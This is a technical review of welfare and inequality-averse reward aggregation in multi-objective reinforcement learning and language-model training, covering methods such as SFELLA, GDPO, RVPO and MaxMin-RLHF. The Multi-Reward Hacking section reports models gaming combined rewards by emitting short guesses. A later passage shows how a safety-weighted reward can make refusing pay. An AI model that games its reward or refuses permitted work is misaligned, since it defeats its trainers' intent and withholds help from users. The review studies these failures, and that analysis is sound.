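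Maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally harder than maximizing the Nash welfare of expected scores. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, even when nothing in the environment is random. The proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible items into a task for an agent, which meets the items one at a time and gives each to one of the users. With three items worth 1 each and two users, the best split is (2, 1), with a Nash welfare of 1.41. If welfare is instead calculated from expected scores, the agent can give the third item to a random user, for expected scores of (1.5, 1.5) and a Nash welfare of 1.5. Randomizing makes the items divisible in expectation, and there is an efficient method for finding the best randomized policy.

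Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a table of the future rewards that each user can expect after each action. It adds the rewards each user has already received and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. They tested it on a taxi serving several routes and on an agent gathering gold, gems and swords. In both tests it reached higher average Nash welfare than the best weighted sum, the same table used without past rewards, and a mixture that optimized one objective at a time. When they raised the value of swords to 50, the weighted-sum agent switched to gathering swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent kept roughly the same mix, because rescaling one objective does not change how the geometric mean ranks outcomes.

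But the algorithm doesn't fully match its stated goal. Its table holds expected future rewards, so it averages over chance events before applying the welfare function. Given a choice between the original coin toss and a sure (2, 2), it would compare (2.5, 2.5) with (2, 2) and choose the toss, even though the toss gives zero Nash welfare whichever way the coin lands. Fan and colleagues prove that the table converges, but they don't claim that the resulting policy is optimal.

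### Steering a trained agent

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They hold that expected welfare can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that an agent should maximize the welfare of expected returns. The nonlinearity shows that the two goals differ, but it doesn't show which one is fair.

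Their method changes the behavior of an agent that has already learned to maximize a plain sum, without retraining it. A second, smaller network called QFair learns from recordings of the agent, with some random actions mixed in. It takes in the current situation and the rewards collected so far, and estimates how much each action will add to the generalized Gini. The new probability of an action is proportional to

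original probability × e^(λ × QFair score)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the agent would take one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and their QFair scores are −1 and 1. At λ = 1, the probabilities become 0.35 and 0.65.

The method first rescales the scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the available actions. With only two actions, the rescaled scores are always −1 and 1 unless the original scores tie, so a trivial gain in fairness changes the agent's behavior as much as a large one.

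QFair also learns to maximize expected welfare, the goal that the paper rejects. Its training rewards are the step-by-step increases in the Gini, which add up to the Gini of the final totals, so averaging them over many runs gives expected welfare. QFair would value the original toss at 1.25 and choose the sure (2, 2), whereas the paper's stated goal favors the toss. In 2020, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer acknowledged the same mismatch in their Gini-trained Q-network, but their policy gradient methods do optimize the welfare of expectations.

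Siddique and colleagues tested the method on three standard training algorithms and three tasks: conserving two species, collecting three resources in a maze of four rooms, and harvesting four crops that regrow. In the species task, the steered agents had the most even results and the highest minimum populations, better even than agents trained on the Gini from the start. The other tasks were less encouraging, as these averages for the algorithm PPO show:

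| Task and agent | Total reward | Lowest objective | Highest objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Four rooms, steered | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Four rooms, Gini-trained | 280 | 57.05 | 146 |
| Harvest, original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Harvest, steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Harvest, Gini-trained | 483 | 52.12 | 203 |

Steering raised the total and reduced the relative spread, but the worst-served objective still got almost nothing. The formula may partly explain this, because an action that the original agent almost never takes remains unlikely unless the correction is strong. Training on the Gini wasn't reliable either. With another algorithm, A2C, the Gini-trained harvester collected 613 points almost entirely from one crop.

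The paper also proves a minimum level of fairness for the original agent, equal to its total reward multiplied by the smallest Gini weight. This guarantee is weak because an agent that gets all its reward from one objective meets it exactly.

### Neglect that totals hide

Adding up rewards over time raises the same question as averaging over chance. Suppose an agent works for eight days and can score (5, 0), (0, 5) or (2, 2) each day. The table shows the average value per day when the ordinary Gini is applied to the totals for all eight days, to the totals for each pair of days, and to each day separately.

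| Schedule | Eight-day totals | Two-day totals | Each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) for four days, then (0, 5) for four | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) on alternate days | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| (2, 2) every day | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Over eight days, the first schedule looks as good as the second, although it neglects each objective for four days in a row. Discounting later rewards, as reinforcement learning usually does, only partly corrects this. If each day counts 10 percent less than the one before, the Gini of the totals is 12.76 for the first schedule, 13.86 for the second and 11.39 for the third.

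The right period over which to balance objectives depends on how long an objective can go without attention before the harm becomes permanent. A household assistant can buy one person's favorite dessert this week and another's the next, but if an industrial plant needs a daily safety check, four extra checks later can't make up for four missed days.

The taxi test by Fan and colleagues included a mixture policy that served one route for 227 steps before switching to the next, an interval they chose because it gave the highest Nash welfare. Passengers on every other route had to wait meanwhile, but a measure of totals would not penalize this long neglect, and the policy scored only slightly below their own algorithm.

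## Experiments with one agent that has several objectives

In most training experiments so far, each reward belonged to something the agent served, such as a species, a road or a user. Researchers have also tried curved aggregators on a single agent's conflicting objectives, such as finishing a task quickly and causing no damage. Early tests used small maps, and recent ones train language models on up to 17 rewards at once.

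### A task and its side effects

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, trained agents in four gridworlds, where an agent moves from square to square:

- In Breakable Bottles, the agent must deliver two bottles. It can carry both at once, but then it may drop one on the way, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
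- In Doors, the shortest route leads through doors. Closing them again takes two extra moves, and walking around them takes four.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, and pushing it aside takes longer.

The agent received a task reward for finishing quickly and an impact penalty for changes such as an open door or a moved box. Smith and colleagues graded it on a third score hidden from the agent, which was the task reward minus a penalty for damage left at the end.

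For each action, the agent predicted its future total on each objective, transformed these totals and added up the results. It therefore averaged over chance before applying the curve. These were the main transforms:

| Name | Transform of a score x |
|---|---|
| MORE | −e^(−x) |
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) |
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) above zero, 1 − e^(−x) otherwise |

MORE, which Rolf had proposed earlier, ranks options exactly as the Kolm-Pollak measure does at κ = 1. The two differ only in the conversion back to the original scale, which doesn't change the order. ELA adds 1 for each objective, which raises every option's total equally and so doesn't change the order either. When Smith and colleagues ran both MORE and ELA, the agents behaved identically.

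SFELLA is a new function that follows ELA for scores below zero and a logarithm for scores above zero. The two pieces meet at zero with the same slope. When all scores are positive, SFELLA ranks options by the geometric mean of their scores after adding 1 to each. P's scores then multiply to 2 × 6 = 12 and Q's to 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, so Q ranks slightly higher.

ELA keeps the Kolm-Pollak limit on compensation. If two objectives both start at zero, no gain in one can offset a loss of more than about 0.69 points in the other. SFELLA's logarithm removes this limit, so from the same starting point a gain of about 4.6 points offsets a loss of 1, a gain of about 594 offsets a loss of 2, and a gain of about 194 million offsets a loss of 3. SFELLA is averse to inequality both above and below zero, which is impossible for a global mean, but this requires giving up scale invariance.

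### SFELLA against a threshold

Vamplew and colleagues had already designed a thresholded method for these gridworlds. It compares impact scores first, treating all scores above a set threshold as equally good, and uses the task scores to break ties. Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated every experiment 100 times. The table shows the average hidden score during training:

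| Gridworld | Thresholded | SFELLA | ELA | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.81 | 6.54 | 4.08 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 16.35 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 3.87 | 4.38 | −9.33 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −10.29 | 5.28 | −14.97 |

SFELLA beat the thresholded method in three of the four gridworlds. Its largest gain was in Breakable Bottles, where the thresholded agent sometimes stopped making progress. While the agent was exploring at random, every way of finishing the task carried too much risk of a broken bottle, so it avoided finishing. This is the decision paralysis that Smith and colleagues warned about. The agent recovered as it explored less, and after training the two methods performed equally well in these three gridworlds. SFELLA's advantage was therefore faster learning, which is useful if mistakes during training do real harm.

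In Sokoban, SFELLA still scored far below the thresholded method after training, at 4.36 against 40. The plain sum scored −4. If 19 of 100 runs scored 40 and the other 81 scored −4, the average would be exactly 4.36, so most of the SFELLA agents had probably learned to push the box into the corner.

The size of the rewards contributed to these failures. Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but finishing a task earned 50 points. Rewards this large also cause a rounding problem for ELA. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − e^(−40) to exactly 1, so an ELA agent treats totals of 40 and 46 as equal, which may be why it did so badly in Doors.

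To find out why SFELLA learned quickly in Breakable Bottles, Smith and colleagues rounded the predicted totals before transforming them. The score was 6.61 when they rounded impact to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 when they rounded it to the nearest whole number, and 1.39 when they rounded it to the nearest 100, which is slightly worse than the thresholded method. This supports their explanation that the agent learns from small differences in impact that a threshold hides. But in Unbreakable Bottles, rounding impact to whole numbers slightly improved the score.

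### Rescaling the rewards

Smith and colleagues expected SFELLA, which uses a smooth curve, to work better than a method with a fixed threshold when the units changed. They multiplied either the task rewards or the impact rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100, which gave 16 comparisons for each objective. When the task rewards were rescaled, SFELLA did significantly better than the thresholded method in 10 comparisons and worse in 5. When the impact rewards were rescaled, it did better in 6 and worse in 2. They describe this as relative robustness in their abstract, but call the support mixed in their results section.

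The second description is more accurate. SFELLA's score in Breakable Bottles fell from 6.54 to −3.49 when the impact rewards were multiplied by 100. Changing the scale of the task rewards hardly affected the thresholded method, because it compares task scores only with each other. But multiplying the impact rewards by 10 lowered its score in the same gridworld from 1.81 to −0.22, because the threshold stayed the same.

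Rescaling also solved SFELLA's problem in Sokoban. With impact rewards 10 times as large, SFELLA scored 40 after training, the same as the thresholded method. So it had failed earlier because the impact rewards were too small compared with the 50 points for reaching the goal.

The plain sum benefited even more. Multiplying the impact rewards by 100 and adding them to the task rewards gives a weighted sum. During training, this sum scored 6.05 in Breakable Bottles, 27.42 in Unbreakable Bottles, 3.95 in Doors and 10.86 in Sokoban, slightly or clearly better than the thresholded method with the original rewards in all four. After training, its scores were within 0.01 points of that method's in every environment. We chose the weight of 100 after seeing the results, which favors the sum, but Vamplew and colleagues had tuned their threshold too. These gridworlds show that ignoring side effects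 lowers performance, but not that avoiding them requires a nonlinear function, since a sum with a suitable weight was enough.

### Food, drink and gold

A separate test compared SFELLA with MORE on a task where the agent has to keep two resources in balance. Each step on the food square adds 0.1 food and uses 0.09 drink, while each step on the drink square adds 0.02 drink and uses 0.018 food. An agent that maximized the plain sum settled on one resource. MORE and SFELLA both kept the resources in balance and behaved almost identically.

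Smith and colleagues then added a square with gold, which the agent never uses up. Both agents almost ignored the square when a visit earned 0.1 gold. When a visit earned 1.6 gold, the MORE agent spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps there. The SFELLA agent spent about 258 and got slightly less food and drink as a result. The MORE agent visited most often when a visit earned 0.2 to 0.4 gold. It visited less often when a visit earned more, because its transform levels off and a few visits were enough.

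Whether that counts in SFELLA's favor depends on what the gold represents. If it represents real usefulness, an agent that ignores large gains is wasteful. If it is a proxy that the agent could inflate, MORE offers some protection because it adds little value for high scores. The experiment had no flawed proxy, so it can't show which curve is safer.

### Rewards for language models

Language model training usually compares responses with each other. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a reward function scores them. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers generally add them up before computing advantages.

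When raw rewards are added together, the reward with the widest range dominates the total. This is called *scale dominance*. In one common setup for teaching models to call software tools, the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1. A response with perfect correctness and a broken format gets 3, while one with a correctness of 1 and the right format gets 2. Training therefore does little to teach the format until the model has nearly mastered correctness.

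*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO also discards information. Suppose the model writes two responses, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now meets both goals. The paper's method, also called GDPO, standardizes each reward separately within the group and then adds them, which doubles the advantages in the second case. According to *SAW*, MO-GRPO was developed independently and uses a similar solution. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call tools, GDPO produced 32.8 percent average accuracy and 80.7 percent correct formatting, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO.

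Standardizing removes each reward's unit and zero point but has the same drawback as range scaling. P and Q would again tie if they were the only two responses.

### The soft minimum of standardized rewards

GDPO still lets a high standardized score on one objective make up for a low one on another. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) replaced GDPO's average with the Kolm-Pollak formula. Their *risk coefficient* k plays the role of κ, so a k near zero gives GDPO and a very large k gives the minimum score. The work comes from Apple, which published a revised version in October 2026.

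Suppose a model has written three responses with the scores of P, P's mirror image and Q. Here are their standardized scores and what the two methods make of them:

| Response | Safety | Usefulness | GDPO (average) | RVPO (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1.11 | 1.31 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Mirror image | 1.31 | −1.11 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Q | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Both methods finish by comparing each response with the average across the training batch. If these three responses were the whole batch, GDPO would make Q less likely and RVPO would make it more likely.

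The effect is different when every reward is either pass or fail, as in the main experiment by Montero and colleagues. If a share p of the responses pass a criterion, the standardized score is √((1−p)/p) for those that pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for those that fail. Each criterion can therefore contribute only two values to the sum of exponentials. This means that within one group, RVPO ranks responses by a weighted count of the criteria they pass, with the weights

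e^(k√(p/(1−p))) − e^(−k√((1−p)/p))

For 16 responses and k = 1, the weights are as follows, next to those implied by GDPO:

| Responses that pass | RVPO weight | GDPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 16 | 47.3 | 4.13 |
| 8 of 16 | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| 1 of 16 | 1.27 | 4.13 |

RVPO gives the easiest criterion about 37 times the weight of the hardest, whereas GDPO weights them equally. RVPO therefore penalizes a response heavily for failing a criterion that nearly all the other responses pass, and only slightly for failing one that nearly all of them fail. With pass-or-fail criteria, it mostly preserves abilities the model already has, although Montero and colleagues describe it as concentrating on bottlenecks. Preserving them could still be valuable, because models often lose such abilities late in training.

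### Results on medical questions

Montero and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on medical prompts. Each prompt came with 5 to 17 criteria, and another language model judged whether each response met them. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with its own scoring criteria. Training lasted 300 steps, with a test every 50. The table gives each method's best and final scores, averaged over five runs.

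| Method | 3B, best / final | 7B, best / final | 14B, best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall grade from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| GRPO, weighted sum of criteria | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
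| RVPO | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

The abstract highlights the 14B result, where RVPO scored 0.254 and GDPO scored 0.207, but GDPO was the weakest method at that size. The minimum scored 0.243, and asking the judge for one overall grade, with no formula for combining criteria, scored 0.242. RVPO's lead over these two is about what variation between runs would produce.

RVPO also didn't score highest in every comparison. At 7B, the mean minus the variance had slightly higher best and final scores than RVPO, and the single overall grade had a higher final score. At 3B, RVPO and the minimum tied on best score.

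The final scores are better evidence for the method, because RVPO's was well above GDPO's at all three sizes. Most of the models got worse late in training, and at 14B, GDPO fell from 0.207 to 0.042 while RVPO fell only to 0.217. A developer who tests often and keeps the best version would gain less from RVPO's higher final scores than one who trains for a fixed number of steps.

Overall scores were higher, but not every dimension improved. In single runs at 7B, RVPO was more accurate and complete than GDPO and took more account of context, but it communicated less well and followed instructions less closely. HealthBench's dimensions differ from the criteria used in training, so the results don't directly show whether the model neglected fewer of its training objectives.

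The methods differed little in two other tests. On 198 graduate-level science questions, with one run per method, the 14B model reached 38.4 percent at best with RVPO and between 36.9 and 41.4 percent with the other methods. With so few questions, chance alone could explain those gaps. In the tool-calling test, which had only two rewards, models learned the required format faster with RVPO than with GDPO, but final accuracy was about the same. The smaller model reached 71.9 percent with both methods, and the larger one reached 80.4 percent with RVPO and 80.7 percent with GDPO.

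### Choosing k

The results depend heavily on k. Montero and colleagues tried a range of values on the 7B model, with one run for each:

| k during training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| rising from 1 to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

Starting the schedule at 1 instead of 0.5 changed the final score from the best to the worst. The scores don't change smoothly with k, which suggests that much of the difference is luck. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule from 0.5 to 2 because of its high final score, which then fell from 0.204 to an average of 0.152 in five later runs. Choosing the best of many single runs usually leads to a drop like this.

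They also chose k using HealthBench itself, with no separate set of questions for tuning. This affects the 3B and 14B results less, because those runs used the 7B schedule without adjusting it.

They suggest estimating k from the first few steps of training. Their formula divides twice the average size of the lowest standardized score by the average variance across rewards, and it gave about 4.4 in the medical runs. But the schedule they chose never raises k above 2, and a constant k of 5, close to the suggested value, led to a steep decline by the end. The formula may give the rough scale of k, but nobody has shown that it finds a good value.

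### Priorities that disappear

The medical criteria came with weights, such as 1.0 for essential ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Montero and colleagues multiplied each reward by its weight and then standardized it, which cancelled the weight. A criterion that gives a reward of 0 or 0.3 has the same standardized scores as one that gives 0 or 1. RVPO and GDPO therefore treated optional criteria as if they were essential. Standardizing removes differences in units, but it also removes any priorities that a designer has expressed through the scale of the rewards.

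Applying the weights after standardizing fixes this. In single runs with a 7B model, it raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly higher than the 0.204 RVPO scored without working weights. Part of RVPO's advantage over GDPO may therefore come from comparing it with a version of GDPO whose weights weren't working either. One run of each isn't enough to be sure, and Montero and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with five runs.

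RVPO did worse with weights applied this way, and the best of three versions had a final score of 0.106. Multiplying a standardized score by 0.3 brings it closer to zero. This makes a failure on an optional criterion less serious, but it also lowers the score for a success, which then has more influence on the soft minimum. A designer could instead put the weights outside the exponentials, as in Cousins's weighted power mean, so that an optional criterion counts for less whether the response passes or fails.

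### A noisy judge

Any aggregator that emphasizes low scores can also emphasize mistakes. Montero and colleagues tested this by corrupting the judge's verdicts on one criterion, the one on which the 3B model was weakest. They measured how much weight the criterion received compared with an equal share:

| Verdicts | RVPO | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter reversed at random | 1.12 | 1.70 |
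| Half reversed at random | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes changed to fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |

When half the verdicts are reversed, they contain no more information than a coin toss. The minimum still gave them more than twice an equal share of the weight, and RVPO gave them 1.19 times an equal share. GDPO would have given them exactly an equal share. A moderate k therefore limits the extra weight, but RVPO still gives a useless reward more weight than a plain average does.

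In the first row of the table, without any corruption, RVPO gave the model's weakest criterion almost exactly an equal share, and the minimum gave it less. This fits the calculation for pass-or-fail rewards, since standardizing hides that the model usually fails a criterion.

The noise had no detectable effect on the HealthBench scores, which changed by less than 0.01. But the errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them. A judge that consistently favors long or flattering answers would be a harder test.

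### Weighting by room for improvement

Other recent methods keep the sum but change its weights during training. *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards that vary more between responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead use the average reward before standardizing, which tells them how far each objective is from its maximum. They multiply each standardized reward by

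(1 − s)^γ

where s is the objective's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ controls the strength of the adjustment. If format averages 0.95 and correctness averages 0.3, then at γ = 0.75 correctness gets about seven times as much weight as format. This comes closer to what inequality-averse measures are meant to do, because the weaker objective gets more weight even if the model fails it on almost every response.

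In a test on mathematics problems with rewards for correct and short answers, this method averaged 49.9 percent accuracy, compared with 47.4 for SAW, 42.6 for GDPO and 40.0 for DVAO. The model had scored 47.8 percent before training, so GDPO and DVAO shortened its answers but made them less accurate. GDPO's answers averaged 487 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 856 for the new method. Wang and colleagues did not test RVPO, and nobody seems to have compared it directly with the new method.

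They also set some of the length rewards to zero at random. When this affected 30 percent of responses, correctness fell by 10.2 percentage points under DVAO, 5.9 under GDPO, and 2.1 to 2.7 under their own method, with one run each. The false zeros made the length reward more variable, and DVAO gives more weight to more variable rewards.

### A test on molecules

No team outside Apple appears to have repeated the HealthBench experiment, but *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested the soft minimum of standardized rewards by training language models to modify molecules for use as drugs. A modification counted as a success if it improved the properties that needed improving and kept the others within set limits.

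| Method | Success with GRPO | Success with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the properties | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Curved aggregator | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| Curved aggregator on a common scale | 48.9% | 47.0% |

The curved aggregator was the geometric mean for GRPO and the soft minimum for GDPO. Before this training, the model succeeded 33.7 percent of the time, so both versions that used an average lowered its success rate.

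This is the strongest result in favor of curved aggregators for a single agent, and the task suits them. A molecule that fails on one property fails overall, however good its other properties are, so the objectives are complements in Fleurbaey's sense. The definition of success also resembles a minimum, which favors aggregators that behave like one.

The common scale improved the results further. Gao and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to convert each property that needed improving to a score between 0 and 1, so that reaching its target always earned 0.5. This is close to matching reference outcomes across objectives, with the chemists' targets determining which levels counted as comparable.

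### When one objective is easier

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found a task where even the minimum failed. They trained models to solve math problems correctly in fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives the share of problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts:

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% |
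| Average of correctness and brevity | 13.8% | 22.0% |
| Minimum of correctness and brevity | 14.2% | 21.9% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3% | 58.1% |

With the average or the minimum, the models stopped working through the problems and wrote a bare answer of about nine tokens. The average failed because a short wrong answer still earns the brevity reward. The minimum rewards only answers that are both short and correct, but the smaller model's guesses met both conditions 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for a model trained on correctness alone, which wrote long solutions. Guessing therefore scored higher under the minimum, and the model never learned to write short, correct solutions.

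Li and colleagues also prove a more general result about anonymous aggregators. Suppose a response earns one reward for being correct and another for being brief. Guessing is always brief and is correct 10 percent of the time. Careful work is correct 91 percent of the time, and 10 percent of its responses are both correct and brief; the rest are not brief. The expected sum of the two rewards is 1.1 for guessing and 1.01 for careful work. The Kolm-Pollak measure at κ = 1 gives 0 to a response that earns neither reward, 0.38 to one that earns either, and 1 to one that earns both. Guessing also averages higher on this measure, at 0.44 compared with 0.41 for careful work.

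Any anonymous aggregator that scores one reward higher than none also ranks guessing above careful work, because it can't score correctness alone higher than brevity alone. Inequality aversion narrows the gap between the two but never reverses the ranking. In the paper's simplified model of GRPO, training with such an aggregator always ends with guessing, whatever the model did at the start. Combining the rewards with unequal weights sometimes helped in the experiments, but a weight that worked for one model failed for another.

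Their solution gives up anonymity. For rewards of 0 or 1, it uses

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a correct and short one earns 1. The two models kept most of their accuracy, and their solutions were 33 and 44 percent shorter than with a reward for correctness alone. Verma's remedy for the search agent worked the same way. Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight on brevity to half had little effect. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised GDPO's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related danger. After the rewards are standardized, a strong secondary reward can outweigh the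 main one, so that training discourages a response the main reward favors.

Like the thresholded method from the gridworlds, these rules require one objective to reach an acceptable level before another counts. The designer must know which objective should come first, and the rules work best when that objective is the harder one. Safety is often the easier one, because a model can be safe by refusing to answer. If safety replaces correctness in the formula and usefulness replaces brevity, a refusal always earns 0.5 at λ = 1. A model whose answers are all either unsafe or both safe and useful would then do better by refusing if fewer than half of them were safe. Raising λ to 4 lowers the reward for refusing to 0.2, so the model would answer even if only a quarter of its answers were safe. The designer therefore still has to decide how much risk to accept for a useful answer when choosing λ.

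## Combining the interests of different stakeholders

Economists designed these measures for cases where the entries are people or groups. But economists usually start from incomes, which have a unit and a zero, whereas developers of language models usually have to infer how well an answer serves a group from its members' choices.

### Rewards learned from choices

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer. A reward model then gives each answer a score r, chosen so that the scores predict the choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model,

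probability of choosing answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

To get a reward for each group, the developer fits a separate model to each group's choices.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption for a wider class of choice models in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Each group's zero point is therefore arbitrary. Adding 4 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the predicted choices, but adding 4 to the safety scores put P above Q under every inequality-averse measure.

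The choices fix the unit of reward, but the size of a reward difference is weak evidence of how much people care. If the first answer gets 90 percent of one group's choices and 60 percent of another's, the rewards for the two answers differ by 2.2 for the first group and 0.41 for the second. The second group may care less, or its members may care a great deal but disagree with each other, or they may have answered carelessly.

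A developer can set the zero point by convention, for example so that the original model's answers have an average reward of zero for every group. The group with the lowest score is then the one that has gained least from training, which may not be the group the model serves worst.

### MaxMin-RLHF

An early attempt to protect minorities in this kind of training maximized the utility of the worst-off group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) observed that a single reward model averages over everyone who supplied choices. In their test with two groups of equal size, such a model correctly predicted 70.4 percent of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted only 42 percent, which is worse than chance.

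Their method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group:

1. Start with one reward model per group and assign each person to the model that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the language model's current behavior.
4. Adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Return to step 3.

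GPT-4 simulated the people, with instructions that gave the two groups different tastes. After four rounds, the method had sorted everyone into the correct group. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and measured how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each cell gives the percentages for the two groups.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
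|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The last column shows how badly a minority can fare under a single reward. But the people whose preferences trained the MaxMin models came equally from both groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that column, MaxMin leads by 3 points or less in five of six cases, and with only 50 test prompts, a lead that small could be due to chance.

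The method also depends on the arbitrary zero points, because subtracting a large enough constant from one group's rewards would make that group the worst-off in step 3 without changing any predictions. *MPO* (2025) objects on practical grounds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

### APPA

In *APPA* (April 2026), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki looked for a way to combine groups' rewards that falls between the average and the minimum. A central server sends the language model's answers to all the groups, and each group keeps its data private and sends back only its rewards.

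These rewards have a common scale. The model predicts how people answer survey questions, and each group's reward measures how closely the model's single prediction matches that group's answers, with 1 for a perfect match. A reward of 0.8 therefore means the same degree of match for every group, although a mismatch may matter more to some groups than to others.

Park and colleagues had already proposed the Kolm-Pollak formula for combining group rewards, with one parameter fixed in advance. APPA gives each group g its own parameter, a_g, and updates it during training. It keeps a running average h_g of the group's past rewards and sets

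a_g = e^((1 − h_g)/0.1) ÷ (the sum of the same term over all groups)

The combined reward for an answer with group rewards r_g is then

log((1/N) Σ e^(a_g r_g))

where N is the number of groups. When the groups' rewards are already nearly equal, with a typical spread below about 10 percent of their mean, APPA uses the plain average instead.

This formula resembles the Kolm-Pollak measure, but its exponents are positive, so it favors unequal rewards when the a_g are equal. For example, if two groups have equal running averages, each has an a_g of 0.5, and an answer with rewards of (0.4, 1) scores 0.361, while one with (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.350. The aversion to inequality comes entirely from the a_g, which are proportional to e^(−10h_g). These are the weights in the gradient of a Kolm-Pollak measure with κ = 10, applied to the running averages h_g. With averages of 0.6 and 0.8, the a_g are 0.88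 and 0.12. If the current rewards are also 0.6 and 0.8, a small gain for the first group counts about 11 times as much as an equal gain for the second. APPA therefore evens out how groups fare over time, while slightly favoring uneven results on individual questions.

Srewa and colleagues trained three small models on two surveys, one comparing countries and the other comparing demographic groups in the United States. The models had to either predict the share of people choosing each option or rank the options by popularity. The table gives the average score across groups, followed by the lowest group's score.

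| Test and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, order, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| US groups, order, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
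| US groups, order, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

APPA usually scored highest on both measures. It wasn't always ahead on the US survey, where the minimum also beat it at predicting shares with the smallest model, by 0.823 to 0.780 on average. The abstract's claim that APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent comes from the fourth row, 0.461 against 0.359. But the lowest group had scored 0.434 before any training, and preliminary training on the most common answer to each question lowered that to 0.329. Most of APPA's advantage over the average therefore comes from recovering more of this loss.

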